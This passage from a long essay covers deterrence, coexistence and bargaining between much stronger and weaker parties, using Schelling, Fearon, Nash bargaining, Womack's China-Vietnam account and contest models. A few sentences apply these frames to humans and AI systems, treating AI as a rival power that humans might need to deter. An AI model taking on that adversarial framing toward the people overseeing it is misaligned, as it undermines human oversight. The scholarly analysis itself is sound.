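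The economist Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, found the same requirement in criminal justice. Convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the difference between what happens to the guilty and what happens to everyone else. Stigler also explained why societies do not punish all crimes as severely as possible. Punishments have to rise with the seriousness of the offence to give offenders a reason not to go further, which economists call marginal deterrence. If a thief loses his hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. If the law executes people for minor assaults as well as for murder, an attacker has no reason to stop short of killing. Heavy penalties would otherwise look like a cheap substitute for police, because a $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction has the same expected cost as a certain fine of $100.

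*Marginal Deterrence at Work* tested Stigler's theory on fifty years of American prison sentences and found that sentences rise with the seriousness of the crime. This finding is evidence about how courts and lawmakers behave, but it does not by itself show that criminals respond as Stigler expected.

States that deter one another need graded threats too. If a country answers every border incident with all-out war, an army that has already crossed the border risks nothing more by marching on the capital. A much weaker party often cannot grade its response. It may have only one desperate measure, such as blowing up a dam, and once it has used that, it has no threat left to deter further attacks.

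### First strikes and survivable retaliation

A threat of retaliation can invite attack if the other side could destroy the means of retaliation first. Schelling imagined a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Baliga and Sjöström call a war that begins this way pre-emptive, as distinct from a preventive war, which a state starts because it fears that its rival will grow stronger.

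Schelling calculated how likely an attack must be before striking first becomes the better choice. Suppose each side values peace at 1, gains 0.5 from a surprise attack, loses 0.5 if the other side surprises it, and gets 0 if both attack at once. Neither wants war, but each might attack through error or madness. If the chance that the other side will attack exceeds one half, striking first is better. If the attacker instead gains 0.9 and the victim loses 0.9, the threshold falls to one in ten.

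In this model, either both sides hold back or both attack, and fear does not build up gradually. Baliga and Sjöström show that fear can spread in a chain reaction when neither side knows how much the other would lose from war. A few aggressors would attack in any case. States that would lose fairly little from war attack because they fear these aggressors, and more cautious states then attack because they fear those states. Under some assumptions, this continues until every type of state attacks, although all the cautious ones would have preferred peace.

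A country can deter a first strike by having a force that would survive it and could still retaliate. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter criticised the widespread belief, which he attributed to Gallois among others, that deterrence follows automatically once both sides can deliver nuclear weapons. If only a tenth of a country's 2,000 bombers would survive an attack, it can retaliate with no more bombers than a country with 200 that would all survive.

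Small forces are also easier to destroy in proportion to their size. Schelling supposed that a defender needs about 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. An attacker that fires everything at once needs roughly the following numbers of missiles to leave the defender with 100.

| Defender's missiles | Attacker's missiles needed | Attacking missiles per target |
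|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 400 | 800 | 2 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 3 |

On these figures, deep cuts in weapons on both sides could make war more likely. A weaker party that cannot afford a large force has to hide the one it has. According to Fried, France has kept at least one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol since the 1970s for this reason. A hidden force also helps the stronger party, because the weaker one no longer has to fire at the first alarm for fear of losing its whole force.

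### Threatening the innocent

France planned to kill millions of Soviet civilians if their government attacked. Those civilians had little say in what their government did, and many were children. Critics object that such a threat holds innocent people hostage, and that it is wrong to be ready to kill them even if no attack ever comes.

The fact that a successful threat hurts nobody does not justify the threat by itself, though this is a common defense. Schelling himself compares such threats to kidnapping, and a kidnapper who returns his victim unharmed for a ransom has still committed a violent crime.

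Schelling's account of first strikes offers a better reply. A weapon that can hurt only people cannot disarm the enemy, so its owner gains nothing by using it first. Weapons aimed at enemy missiles tempt both sides to strike early, so although they seem more humane, they may bring about the war in which the same civilians die. This reply is persuasive to someone who judges threats by their likely results, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that a conditional intention to kill the innocent is wrong in itself. Both could agree that a country should rely on denial where its defences are good enough. The choice is harder for a country whose defences would fail, because it must either threaten civilians or leave its own people open to conquest.

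### What happens as the gap in capability widens

As the stronger party becomes more capable, a fixed threat tends to deter it less. Better technology may let it get more from the same land, raising *G* from 20 to 50 while the weaker party can still do harm worth only 30. The harm may also shrink, because a richer society can rebuild faster. *q* falls if the stronger party can intercept missiles, find hidden submarines or foresee a plot. If *H* drops to 15 and *q* to 0.4, the expected harm from retaliation is only 6, too little to protect even the original province.

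Experiments and the record of past wars can help establish how much harm weaker parties can do in practice, and Mohseni has proposed a measure of the harm that humans could do to AI systems. A weaker party that can spoil what the stronger party wants is in a better position than one that can only impose a fixed penalty, as long as the stronger party cannot stop it. The stronger party may also come to want the prize less. For example, a country that can make fuel cheaply at home has less reason to invade a neighbour for oil, so even a small threat may be enough to deter it.

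## Coexistence as a goal

Coexistence requires the stronger party to let the weaker decide some matters, even where the stronger would gain by taking them over. It also requires the weaker party to accept being weaker, which usually means giving up any plan to overturn the relationship. Neither has to like the other. China and Vietnam, for example, claim many of the same islands and still trade across a peaceful border.

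Coexistence does not exclude deterrence, because threats can hold a relationship together, as can trade or affection.

### Forms of coexistence

The simplest form of coexistence is mutual avoidance, in which the parties keep apart because neither has anything the other wants enough to go and get. Mohseni accepts that a much stronger party might leave a weaker one exactly as well off as before, if it could get all it wanted elsewhere. Avoidance ends when the stronger party finds a use for something the weaker one has. The stronger party may not need force to get it, because it may be able to outbid the weaker one for land or energy.

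In a truce, two sides stop fighting without settling what they fought about. The truce holds as long as both expect to lose more than they would gain by fighting on. Either side may use the pause to rearm, so a truce is most likely to break when one side recovers faster than the other.

A modus vivendi, Latin for "way of living", is a set of rules that both sides accept without agreeing on what is just. It covers everyday matters, such as who may fish where, so each side has more to lose than under a truce. It ends when one side decides it would do better without the rules.

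In exchange mutualism, trade alone leaves both parties better off than if they had never met. In nature, partners discourage cheating by punishing it or by switching to other partners, and Mohseni notes that both methods require the ability to withhold something the cheat needs. The relationship usually ends when the stronger party finds a substitute. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) warns that it can deteriorate earlier if one side shifts its burdens onto the other or takes most of the benefit.

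Care mutualism also leaves both parties better off, but only because the stronger party values the weaker's welfare. It can therefore last after the stronger party no longer needs the weaker. For example, a farmer who sells his sheep may keep feeding his old sheepdog. The risk is that the farmer will stop caring about the dog, or that it will pass to an heir who never cared about it.

### Rawls's objection to a modus vivendi

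The philosopher John Rawls thought a modus vivendi too fragile a basis for a just society. As Fossen explains in *Modus Vivendi Beyond the Social Contract* (2017), Rawls meant an agreement "founded on a convergence of self- or group interests", which loses its support when those interests diverge. Rawls compared it to a treaty between two hostile states, each ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense when it can. If only deterrence sustains the treaty, the stronger state loses its reason to comply once its neighbour's army decays or the disputed land becomes more valuable.

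Rawls preferred what he called an overlapping consensus, in which people of different religions and philosophies each endorse the same basic principles of justice for their own reasons. *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* explains that he expected it to last longer because people who support an arrangement on moral grounds should keep supporting it even if they gain the power to overturn it.

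Defenders of the modus vivendi have several replies. The political theorist John Horton denies that it has to rest on self-interest alone. He asks only that a settlement preserve peace and security and be generally acceptable to the parties, who may accept it for moral or cultural reasons as well as practical ones. John Gray argues that there are many good ways of life and that no single conception of justice fits them all, so people need common institutions rather than common values. Fabian Wendt thinks a consensus on justice is impossible.

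Fossen is not fully persuaded, because it is hard to know in advance that a consensus is impossible, and the defenders have not shown that seeking one endangers peace. They also don't want to endorse every kind of peace, since Hobbes's absolute ruler could provide one. But once they say which kinds are good enough, they seem to need their own contested view of justice. Fossen would start instead from the question "what can I live with?", which people living under a political order can ask themselves.

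Rawls and his critics are mostly thinking of citizens of one state, where coexistence based on self-interest can be fairly stable. A party that loses an election may accept the result because it expects to win a later one, but a party that will always be weaker has no such prospect. Horton's wider range of motives helps the weaker party only if the stronger one has some of them. Rawls's remedy, agreement on principles of justice, is no easier to obtain between unequal states. Athens and Melos would have needed such an agreement, but the Athenian envoys refused even to discuss justice.

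### Womack's theory of asymmetric relations

Some very unequal states have lived side by side for centuries without any such agreement. Brantly Womack's *China and Vietnam* attributes this to an exchange of deference for autonomy. The weaker state acknowledges the stronger one's superior power and does not pose as a challenger, though it need not take orders. In return, the stronger state recognises the weaker one's right to run its own affairs. *Basic Structure of Asymmetric Relationships* (Womack, 2015) argues that each side's commitment depends on the other's. The weaker state has to treat its neighbour's power as a threat if its autonomy is not recognised, and the stronger state is tempted to control a neighbour that does not defer to it.

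The theory grew out of Womack's visits to China and Vietnam between 1985 and 1991, when the two countries were enemies. Vietnam's experts on China seemed hypersensitive to every Chinese gesture, while China's experts on Vietnam were thinking about global strategy and seemed out of touch with Vietnam. Both groups knew more than he did, so he doubted that ignorance was the cause. He concluded that Vietnam watches China more closely because it has far more to gain or lose from the relationship. China may overlook how a policy will affect Vietnam, and Vietnam may then mistake the oversight for a plot. If Vietnam reacts angrily, China sees hostility that it doesn't think it provoked, and may respond with a real threat.

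Unequal stakes also help to explain why stronger states often fail to win. According to *Asymmetry and Conflict* (2015), the weaker side may be fighting for its existence while the stronger side fights a limited war, and the result can be a stalemate. Suppose each side loses 10 units of value per year of war, control of the weaker state is worth 20 to the stronger, and independence is worth 100 to the weaker. The stronger state would lose more than it gained by fighting for more than two years, while the weaker one has reason to hold out for up to ten. If both knew this, the stronger state would not attack. But if new weapons cut the stronger state's losses to 1 a year, it would have reason to fight for up to twenty years and could outlast its opponent. The theory therefore works only while the stronger side's losses from war remain high.

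Habit keeps the arrangement going in peacetime. If both sides expect next year to be much like the last, neither will take one border incident for the start of a war. New situations are more dangerous because neither side knows what to expect. Womack finds that states manage the risk by setting some disputes aside and by using diplomatic ritual, such as formal visits, to show that they still respect each other.

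*Asymmetry and Conflict* cites a count of 198 wars between 1800 and 1999 in which one side had more than ten times the force of the other. Weaker states often prevailed, and most wars of the past sixty years ended in negotiation rather than surrender. But the book containing this chapter, Womack's *Asymmetry and International Relationships* (2015), starts from relationships in which the stronger side cannot impose its preferences without unacceptable losses, which excludes cases like Melos. Womack can explain how a weak state gets along with a strong neighbour that cannot easily subdue it, but not which weak states will have such a neighbour.

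### China and Vietnam

Vietnam was part of China for about a thousand years before it became independent in 968. *Sustainable International Leadership* (Womack, 2010) describes how its first emperor sent tribute to China's Song dynasty, which recognised him as a local king. When he and his son were murdered in 979, the Song saw an opportunity and invaded, but failed. The Mongols, who then conquered China, invaded Vietnam three times and could not hold it. After the third invasion, the Vietnamese offered tribute and sent home the generals they had captured.

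China's Ming dynasty promised to restore a Vietnamese royal family that a usurper had overthrown, but in 1407 it annexed Vietnam with an army of more than 215,000. The officials China sent were incompetent, and Vietnam could not feed the occupying army, so China had to bring in rice. By 1427 the guerrilla leader Le Loi had won. About 86,000 defeated soldiers went back to China, and Vietnam resumed its tribute. Le Loi later deposed a figurehead king and sent Beijing a golden effigy of himself to be punished in his place. Apart from another failed Chinese invasion in 1788, the relationship then remained largely stable until 1885, when China gave up its claim to be Vietnam's overlord under pressure from France.

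This history supports Womack's account of costly stalemate, but it is harder to tell how much deference contributed. Vietnam was already paying tribute when the Song invaded, and China gave up its claim to Vietnamese territory only after twenty years of expensive occupation. Womack argues that Le Loi's victory was necessary but not sufficient, because China would have felt bound in honour to treat Vietnam as an enemy if he had massacred his prisoners or demanded equality. That is plausible, though nobody can check it. Womack also says that the two countries' relative power did not change much over these nine centuries, so the long peace does little to answer Rawls's worry about what happens when the balance of power shifts.

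The relationship broke down again in the 1970s. The communist government in Hanoi had defeated the American-backed government in Saigon and reunified Vietnam. It then allied with the Soviet Union and dropped its wartime deference to China. China invaded in 1979, and the two remained hostile until 1991. Womack treats this as a vicious circle of misperception in an unfamiliar situation, complicated by a conflict over Cambodia. Misperception cannot be the whole explanation, because Vietnam's alliance with the Soviet Union, China's rival, gave China something real to fear. Neither side won or apologised. Womack calls the calmer relationship that followed "mature asymmetry", because both sides had learned how much hostility harmed them.

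China and Vietnam still observe the formalities of this relationship. In November 2026, Vietnam's leader, To Lam, told China's president, Xi Jinping, that Vietnam views China as its most important strategic support, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China-Vietnam top-level exchanges inject positive energy into regional peace, development* (2026). To Lam also asked for more balanced trade, Tuoi Tre News reported in *Vietnam, China asked to keep elevating strategic trust* (2026).

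Vietnam defers much less over the disputed islands. Radio Free Asia's *Satellite pics reveal Vietnamese construction boom in disputed Spratly chain* (2026) identified Vietnamese building work at 27 sites. One analyst thought Vietnam probably hoped to deter China from interfering with its fishing and offshore oil and gas. Carlyle Thayer, who tested Womack's theory on this dispute, describes Vietnam's approach as "struggle and cooperation". Vietnam exchanges visits with China and builds economic ties while it modernises its armed forces.

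### Coexisting or merely kept

A weaker party can be safe and well fed without coexisting with the stronger one, because coexistence also requires some independence. Mutualism is about how well each party does. A party that is merely kept lives on terms that the stronger party sets and can change alone. To coexist, the weaker party must have aims of its own and be able to act on some of them without permission, though it may still be dominated if the stronger party could take that freedom away.

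A protectorate is a state that relies on a stronger one for its defence and usually lets it run its foreign policy. Whether it coexists with its protector depends on who decides when their interests differ. Neither Hanoi nor Saigon was formally a protectorate during the Vietnam War, but both depended on a patron. In Womack's account, China respected Hanoi's right to make its own decisions, while the United States subordinated Saigon to its policy of containing communism. On that account, Hanoi coexisted with China, while Saigon was closer to being controlled by the United States. A protectorate may also struggle to end the arrangement, because the protector can use the troops that defend it to stop it from leaving.

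Wolves in a nature reserve hunt and breed much as they would anywhere else. In daily life they are more independent than many protectorates. But people drew the boundary and can move it if the land becomes valuable enough. The reserve also protects the wolves mainly from people, so it seldom leaves them better off than if humans had never existed. It therefore falls short of care mutualism, even if the wardens care about the wolves. It is closer to mutual avoidance, except that people alone set the terms and the wolves cannot know them.

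Mohseni describes domestication as a mutualism in which one partner gains substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care. Biologists measure the benefits of mutualism by reproductive success, and by that measure chickens, which number in the billions, have done extremely well. Mohseni instead measures benefits by how well each party's preferences are satisfied, and a hen in a cramped cage may do worse on that measure than her wild ancestors did. Whichever measure is used, the farmer controls where farm animals live, when they breed and often when they die.

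Breeding can also change what an animal wants. A sheepdog may love herding, but only because people bred its ancestors to love it. When the stronger party can shape what the weaker party wants, the weaker party's contentment is poor evidence of coexistence. A barn cat that catches its own food and could live elsewhere is a better example of coexistence with a farmer than the sheepdog is.

Mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. A cell can hardly ever do without its mitochondria, so they are more secure than farm animals, which a farmer can sell. They are also less independent, because a mitochondrion could not live outside the cell and probably has no aims separate from the cell's. It is better to think of it as part of its host than as something the host keeps. A weaker party that merged with a stronger one in this way might survive as long as the stronger did, but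 they would no longer be two separate parties that could coexist.

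## Peace terms when one side would probably win

Womack's theory covers strong states that could not subdue a neighbour without unacceptable losses. Other stronger parties would probably win, and would gain more from victory than they lost in the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that even these parties would not necessarily fight. Both sides lose something in a war, and it ends in some division of whatever they fought over. If they agreed on the expected division beforehand, they would avoid those losses. To explain a war between rational parties, one therefore has to show why they missed a deal that was better for both, not only that one or both expected to gain from fighting. The philosopher Simon Goldstein has since applied this model to humans and AI systems.

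### The bargaining range

Suppose that 100 units of territory are at stake and the winner of a war takes them all. The stronger party would win with probability 0.9. Whoever won, the stronger party would lose the equivalent of 5 units by fighting, and the weaker party 8. The stronger party can then expect 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 from war, and the weaker party 0.1 × 100 − 8 = 2. Neither will accept less than it expects from war, so the stronger party must get at least 85 units and at most 98, which leaves the weaker party its 2. Any division between these limits is better for both than war.

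In general, if the stronger party wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c* and *d* as fractions of the prize, the range runs from *p − c* to *p + d*. Changing the odds moves the range but leaves its width at *c + d*. With even odds and the same costs, for example, it would run from 45 to 58, which is again 13 units wide.

The range of peaceful deals cannot extend past 100, and this limit matters when one party is very weak. If the stronger party's chance of winning were 0.95, the weaker party would expect 5 − 8 = −3 from war and would rather hand over everything than fight. Peaceful deals would still exist, but they would include total surrender.

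Even when both sides would profit from war, there is a range of settlements that both would prefer. A lecture in Slantchev's *Introduction to International Relations* (2005) gives the example of a dispute over land worth $10 billion. One side has a 65 percent chance of winning, and war would cost it $2 billion and its opponent $1 billion. After these costs, war would bring the stronger side $4.5 billion on average and its opponent $2.5 billion. The total is $7 billion, so a settlement leaves $3 billion more to share.

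Fearon needs three assumptions. First, there must be some true probability that each side would win, even if nobody knows it. Second, neither side can enjoy gambling, so each must like a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. If the parties dislike risk, the range of terms both prefer to war gets wider, and it would exist even if fighting itself did no damage. Third, the parties must be able to divide the prize finely enough for some division to fall within that range.

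The third assumption looks the most doubtful. If the whole territory had to go to one side, the weaker party would get nothing from a settlement and would prefer to fight for its expected 2. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could cause a war, but he doubts that many prizes are indivisible by nature. The stronger party could take all the land and pay the weaker one 5. Princes used to buy and sell territory, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out building contracts. A lottery would be harder to enforce between very unequal parties, because a stronger party that lost the draw could still expect 85 from fighting.

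Fearon thinks domestic politics is usually the real obstacle to dividing what two states are fighting over. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over who should be king of Spain. The rival candidates could in principle have taken turns, but no public would have accepted it. Slantchev adds that leaders may call something indivisible as a bargaining tactic, since a government that has publicly ruled out sharing a city will find it hard to back down. Even independence can be partial, as Athens's offer to Melos shows.

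### Which deal the parties reach

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked what two rational bargainers should expect to get if they are equally skilled and know each other's preferences. He required that no other available deal be better for both, that parties in identical positions gain equally, and that removing deals they would not have chosen leave the result unchanged. The result also could not depend on the scale used to measure either party's payoffs, since payoffs have no natural unit. Nash proved that the only rule meeting these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each would get without a deal.

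If the stronger party's share is *x*, it gains *x* − 85 over war and the weaker party gains 98 − *x*. The product of these gains is largest halfway between 85 and 98, so the stronger party gets 91.5 and the weaker 8.5. Each gets 6.5 more than it expects from war. The gains are equal because, in this example, each extra unit is worth as much as the last. The weaker party gets 1.5 less than it would if the shares matched each side's chance of victory, which for the weaker party is 10 percent, because war would cost it more than it would cost the stronger party.

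Assuming that both parties bargain with equal skill is generous to the weaker one. If the stronger party can make a final demand, it can ask for almost 98 and leave the weaker party just over 2. In Fearon's model, one state seizes what it wants and the other must accept or fight. If neither state has private information, the first takes as much as it can without provoking the second to fight.

### Choosing what to threaten

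So far the disagreement point has been a fixed kind of war. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, instead let the parties choose their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe his theory as a two-stage game. Each side first chooses what it will do if talks fail, and the two threats together set the disagreement point. The parties then bargain from that point by the rule above.

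*Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) explains that when the parties can transfer payoffs like money, only the difference between their disagreement payoffs matters. Each side gets half of the total, plus or minus half of that difference. In the example, the stronger party gets 50 + (85 − 2)/2 = 91.5. A party therefore wants its threat to make failure to agree worse for the other side than for itself.

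The table adds one threat at a time to the original war. Each threat would destroy another 14 units, but the burden falls differently.

| Added threat | Stronger's payoff if talks fail | Weaker's payoff if talks fail | Stronger's share of the deal | Weaker's share of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 85 | 2 | 91.5 | 8.5 |
| **Weaker wrecks the stronger's port** | 75 | −2 | 88.5 | 11.5 |
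| **Weaker burns its own crops** | 81 | −8 | 94.5 | 5.5 |
| **Stronger bombards the weaker's towns** | 83 | −10 | 96.5 | 3.5 |

The weaker party gets better terms by threatening the port but worse terms by threatening its own crops. The economist John Harsanyi concluded from Nash's theory that a threat strengthens a bargainer only if it raises the opponent's losses from conflict by a higher proportion than the bargainer's own. He recalled this at a 1994 seminar published on the Nobel Prize (2017) website. In the example, both sides start with 6.5 to lose if talks fail, so a threat helps only if it adds more units to the opponent's loss than to the threatening party's own.

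A party that can threaten little is therefore in a worse position than its chance of victory suggests. The threat of bombardment reduces the weaker party's share by more than half, even though the bombardment would not make the stronger party more likely to win. The weaker party can respond by making itself harder to hurt. If shelters and food stores cut its losses from war from 8 to 4, its share rises from 8.5 to 10.5. Increasing the stronger party's losses by 4 would raise the weaker party's share by the same amount.

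All this assumes that a party will carry out its threat if talks fail. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, two players can share 6 units if they cooperate. Without a deal, the first would get 1 and the second 5, but the first can threaten an action that leaves both with nothing. This threat has no effect in an ordinary equilibrium analysis, because the first player would lose its 1 unit by carrying it out. Nash's theory assumes the threat would be carried out, and gives each player 3.

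*A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal repeatedly. In Abreu and Pearce's earlier paper, each party may, with some small probability, be a stubborn type that sticks to a fixed strategy. A rational party can then secure almost all of its share under Nash's theory by imitating such a type, making the same demand in every round and carrying out its threat while it waits. This result depends on enforceable contracts, which a weaker party may not have.

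### Peace below the baseline

Now suppose that before the two parties met, the weaker one held 30 of the 100 units and the stronger one 70. The Nash deal wastes nothing, neither side could do better by fighting, and it could last as long as the odds and costs stay the same. But it leaves the weaker party with 8.5 units, 21.5 fewer than if the two had never met.

Better bargaining could not solve this problem. Any deal in the range gives the weaker party at most 15, half of what it had. If a mediator proposed going back to 70 and 30, the stronger party would refuse, because it can expect 85 from war. The stronger party would fight to overturn any division that leaves the weaker party at or above its no-interaction baseline, so no stable deal passes this test of fairness.

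Nash did not face this problem in his 1950 paper because he assumed that neither person could affect the other's welfare without consent. If talks failed, each kept what he had, so the disagreement point and the baseline were the same. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each on his own scale, and neither could have ended up worse off than he began. Nash's phrase "fair bargains" reasonably describes such swaps. But if the same rule were applied to a mugging, it would divide the gains from avoiding a fight and still leave the victim poorer than before the mugging.

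The baseline is not always a fair standard either. The weaker party may have stolen its 30 units, or may control the only well in a drought. If a deal leaves a party below its baseline, the other side's power has harmed it, but whether that harm is unjust depends partly on how each side came to hold what it had.

If war cost the stronger party more than 20, it would expect less from attacking than the 70 it already has. The weaker party could then ignore its threats and keep the 30, as long as the stronger party could not commit itself to fighting at a loss. If it could commit itself, Nash's 1953 theory would still give the weaker party less than 30 unless war cost the stronger party at least 48. At a cost of 25, for example, the weaker party's share would be 18.5.

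### Private information and reasons to bluff

If both sides know all these numbers, they should always find a deal. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational parties might still fight. One is the commitment problem, which is most serious when power is shifting. The other is that each side knows things about itself that the other does not, and has reasons to mislead the other about them.

Private information can make the two sides disagree about the odds. Suppose the weaker party has a secret plan and believes it has a 25 percent chance of winning. It expects 25 − 8 = 17 from war and will accept no less. The stronger party, still sure of its 90 percent, insists on 85, which leaves only 15. They cannot agree because their estimates of victory add up to 115 percent, and the excess of 15 points is more than the 13 units that peace would save.

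Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would make the same estimate of each side's chance of winning, so any disagreement must come from information that only one side has. Both sides could gain by sharing it. However, a party that reveals its plan gives the enemy a chance to prepare, and a party with no plan has an incentive to pretend it has one.

The parties can also agree about the odds and still fight, because neither knows how much the other minds the costs of war. Suppose the stronger party doesn't know whether war would cost the weaker one 8 or only 1. A vulnerable opponent, with a cost of 8, would accept as little as 2 of the 100 at stake, while one with a cost of 1 would hold out for 9. The stronger party can safely demand 91, or it can demand 98 and risk a war that is worth 85 to it. If it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its opponent is vulnerable,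 the larger demand brings 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 85 = 94.1 on average. It will therefore demand 98 and accept a 30 percent chance of war.

A hardened opponent would like to avoid war by announcing that it is hardened, but a vulnerable one would make the same claim to get better terms. Fearon proves that if making the claim carries no penalty and the stronger party does not choose its demands at random, the stronger party will ignore the claim, and the risk of war stays the same. To be convincing, a signal must impose a burden or risk that a vulnerable party would not accept. Mobilising an army may be convincing for this reason, but it can also cause the war it was meant to prevent.

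In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to bluff. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

The war that Japan started against Russia in 1904, and won, is closer to the case of a weaker party with a secret. Russian leaders, like most European observers, were almost certain that Russia would win, so they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. Telling the Russians this would not have persuaded them, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it.

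Fearon doubted that private information explains most disagreements about strength. If it did, leaders who met a stubborn opponent would sometimes lower their estimate of their own chances of victory, but he knew of no clear case in which they did. Leaders may often misjudge the odds simply because wars are complicated, a source of error that a model of perfectly rational parties leaves out.

### Whether a large gap makes misjudgement more likely

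In the example of the hidden costs, the odds of victory don't change the stronger party's gamble. With even odds, it would choose between demanding 51 and 58, with war worth 45, and every comparison would come out the same. The odds matter only when the gap in power is so large that the weaker party could expect almost nothing from war. If the stronger party had a 99 percent chance of winning, even a hardened opponent would expect nothing from fighting, so the stronger party could demand practically everything without risking war.

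A large gap in power can make the outcome easier to foresee. A secret weapon that doubles the weaker party's chance of winning from 1 to 2 percent changes the odds too little to eliminate a bargaining range 13 units wide. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) compares a world with predictable outcomes to a poker game in which each player is dealt the same hand every round. Players would soon learn who held what, and the sure losers would stop betting. On this view, known differences in power affect the terms of settlements, and most wars come from what the parties do not know. It also implies that nobody can reliably predict which crises will end in war, because the governments involved could make the same prediction and settle.

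Willingness to fight is harder to observe than military strength, and the weak have reasons to fight even when they expect to lose. Fearon suggests that small nations such as the Finns and the Chechens have fought losing wars against much larger powers to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. The stronger side may also give the weaker side too little attention, as China did with Vietnam in Womack's account and Russia did with Japan in 1904.

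A stronger party also has less reason to be careful when it would lose less in a war. If its war losses would be 20 in the example, it would demand 98 only if it thought its opponent was more than 75 percent likely to be vulnerable. With losses of 5 the threshold is about 46 percent, and with no losses it is 12.5 percent. When the stronger party's losses would be small, a wrong guess does it little harm, even though the weaker party may lose everything.

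If the stronger party could read its opponent perfectly, it would demand 91 from a hardened opponent and 98 from a vulnerable one, and both would give in. A stronger party that was unsure and cautious would demand 91 from both, leaving the vulnerable one with 9 instead of 2. Being hard to read therefore gives the weaker party leverage, which it loses as the stronger party gets better at predicting what it will accept.

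## How much a weaker side can resist: contest models and evidence

The range of peaceful settlements depends on each side's chance of winning a war, which the examples so far have taken as given. In practice, both sides influence that chance by deciding how much to spend on fighting. A poor country may put most of its people under arms while a rich one keeps most of its people at work, so the gap in military strength can be much smaller than the gap in wealth. Economists study these choices with contest models, in which each side gives up resources to improve its chance of winning.

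### The contest success function

A contest model needs a rule that turns effort into chances of victory, called a contest success function. The most common one is

*p = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)*

where *F1* and *F2* are the two sides' fighting efforts and *p* is the first side's chance of winning. The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of conflict, meaning how much an advantage in effort matters. If one side puts in twice as much effort as the other, it wins 54 percent of the time when *m* is 0.25, 67 percent when *m* is 1 and 94 percent when *m* is 4. When *m* is 0 the outcome is a pure lottery. As *m* grows without limit, the side that spends more becomes certain to win.

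The same formula can describe a division of the prize, with *p* as the first side's share. Parties that neither avoid nor seek risk make the same choices under either reading.

In *Economics of Conflict*, their survey of the field, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) knew of no attempt to estimate such functions from data. The values of *m* in the examples below are therefore illustrations, not measurements of real wars.

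### The paradox of power

In *The Paradox of Power*, the economist Hirshleifer (1991) observed that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer or larger opponents. His explanation was that they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

Suppose one side has 80 units of resources and the other has 20. Each unit can either produce one unit of goods or go into fighting. The contest success function then determines each side's share of all the goods produced.

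Let *Y* be total output after both sides have set aside their fighting efforts. The first side receives *pY*. One more unit of fighting effort raises its share by *mp(1 − p)/F1*, which is worth *mp(1 − p)Y/F1*. That unit would otherwise have added 1 to output, of which the first side would have received *p*. The first side does best when the gain equals the loss, so *F1 = m(1 − p)Y*. By the same reasoning, *F2 = mpY*.

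Dividing one equation by the other gives *F1/F2 = (1 − p)/p*. The contest success function makes the right-hand side equal to *(F2/F1)^m*, and both can be true only if *F1 = F2*. The two sides therefore fight equally hard and split the output equally, however unequal they were to begin with. Each puts *m/(m + 1)* of the two sides' average resources, which are 50 here, into fighting. When *m* is 0.25, each puts in 10, which is half of what the poorer side owns and an eighth of what the richer side owns. Output falls to 80, and each side gets 40.

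However, the poorer side cannot spend more than it has. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the result holds only if the poorer side's resources exceed *m/(m + 2)* of the richer side's. If the two sides have resources of 80 and 20, the poorer side reaches its limit when *m* is two thirds. At higher values of *m*, it puts everything into fighting, while the richer side can still increase its effort.

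| Decisiveness | Richer side's fighting effort | Poorer side's fighting effort | Output left | Richer side gets | Poorer side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.25** | 10 | 10 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| **1** | 25 | 20 | 55 | 31 | 25 |
| **2** | 30 | 20 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| **4** | 31 | 20 | 49 | 42 | 8 |

Without fighting, the two sides would have had 80 and 20. When *m* is 1, the poorer side still gains, though it remains poorer. When *m* is 4, it loses more than half of what it started with. The richer side then has a larger share of the total than before, but fighting has cut that total in half.

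The paradox depends on all output being open to seizure, because a richer side that could protect its goods would have less to lose. The exact equality also depends on both sides being indifferent to risk and on each side's work being just as useful without the other's. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that if either assumption fails, the side with more resources also has the better chance of winning.

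In this model, a side that is better at producing does even worse than one that simply owns more. It gives up more output for each unit it moves into fighting, so it fights less. If one side produces twice as much from each unit and *m* is 1, the less productive side gets about 59 percent of the total, provided both have enough resources to fight as much as they want. Garfinkel and Skaperdas connect this to how kings and knights lived well through their skill at violence, and seldom through their productivity. Being more capable therefore helps a side in a contest only if it is better at fighting or can quickly turn its other abilities to fighting.

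### Experiments with unequal players

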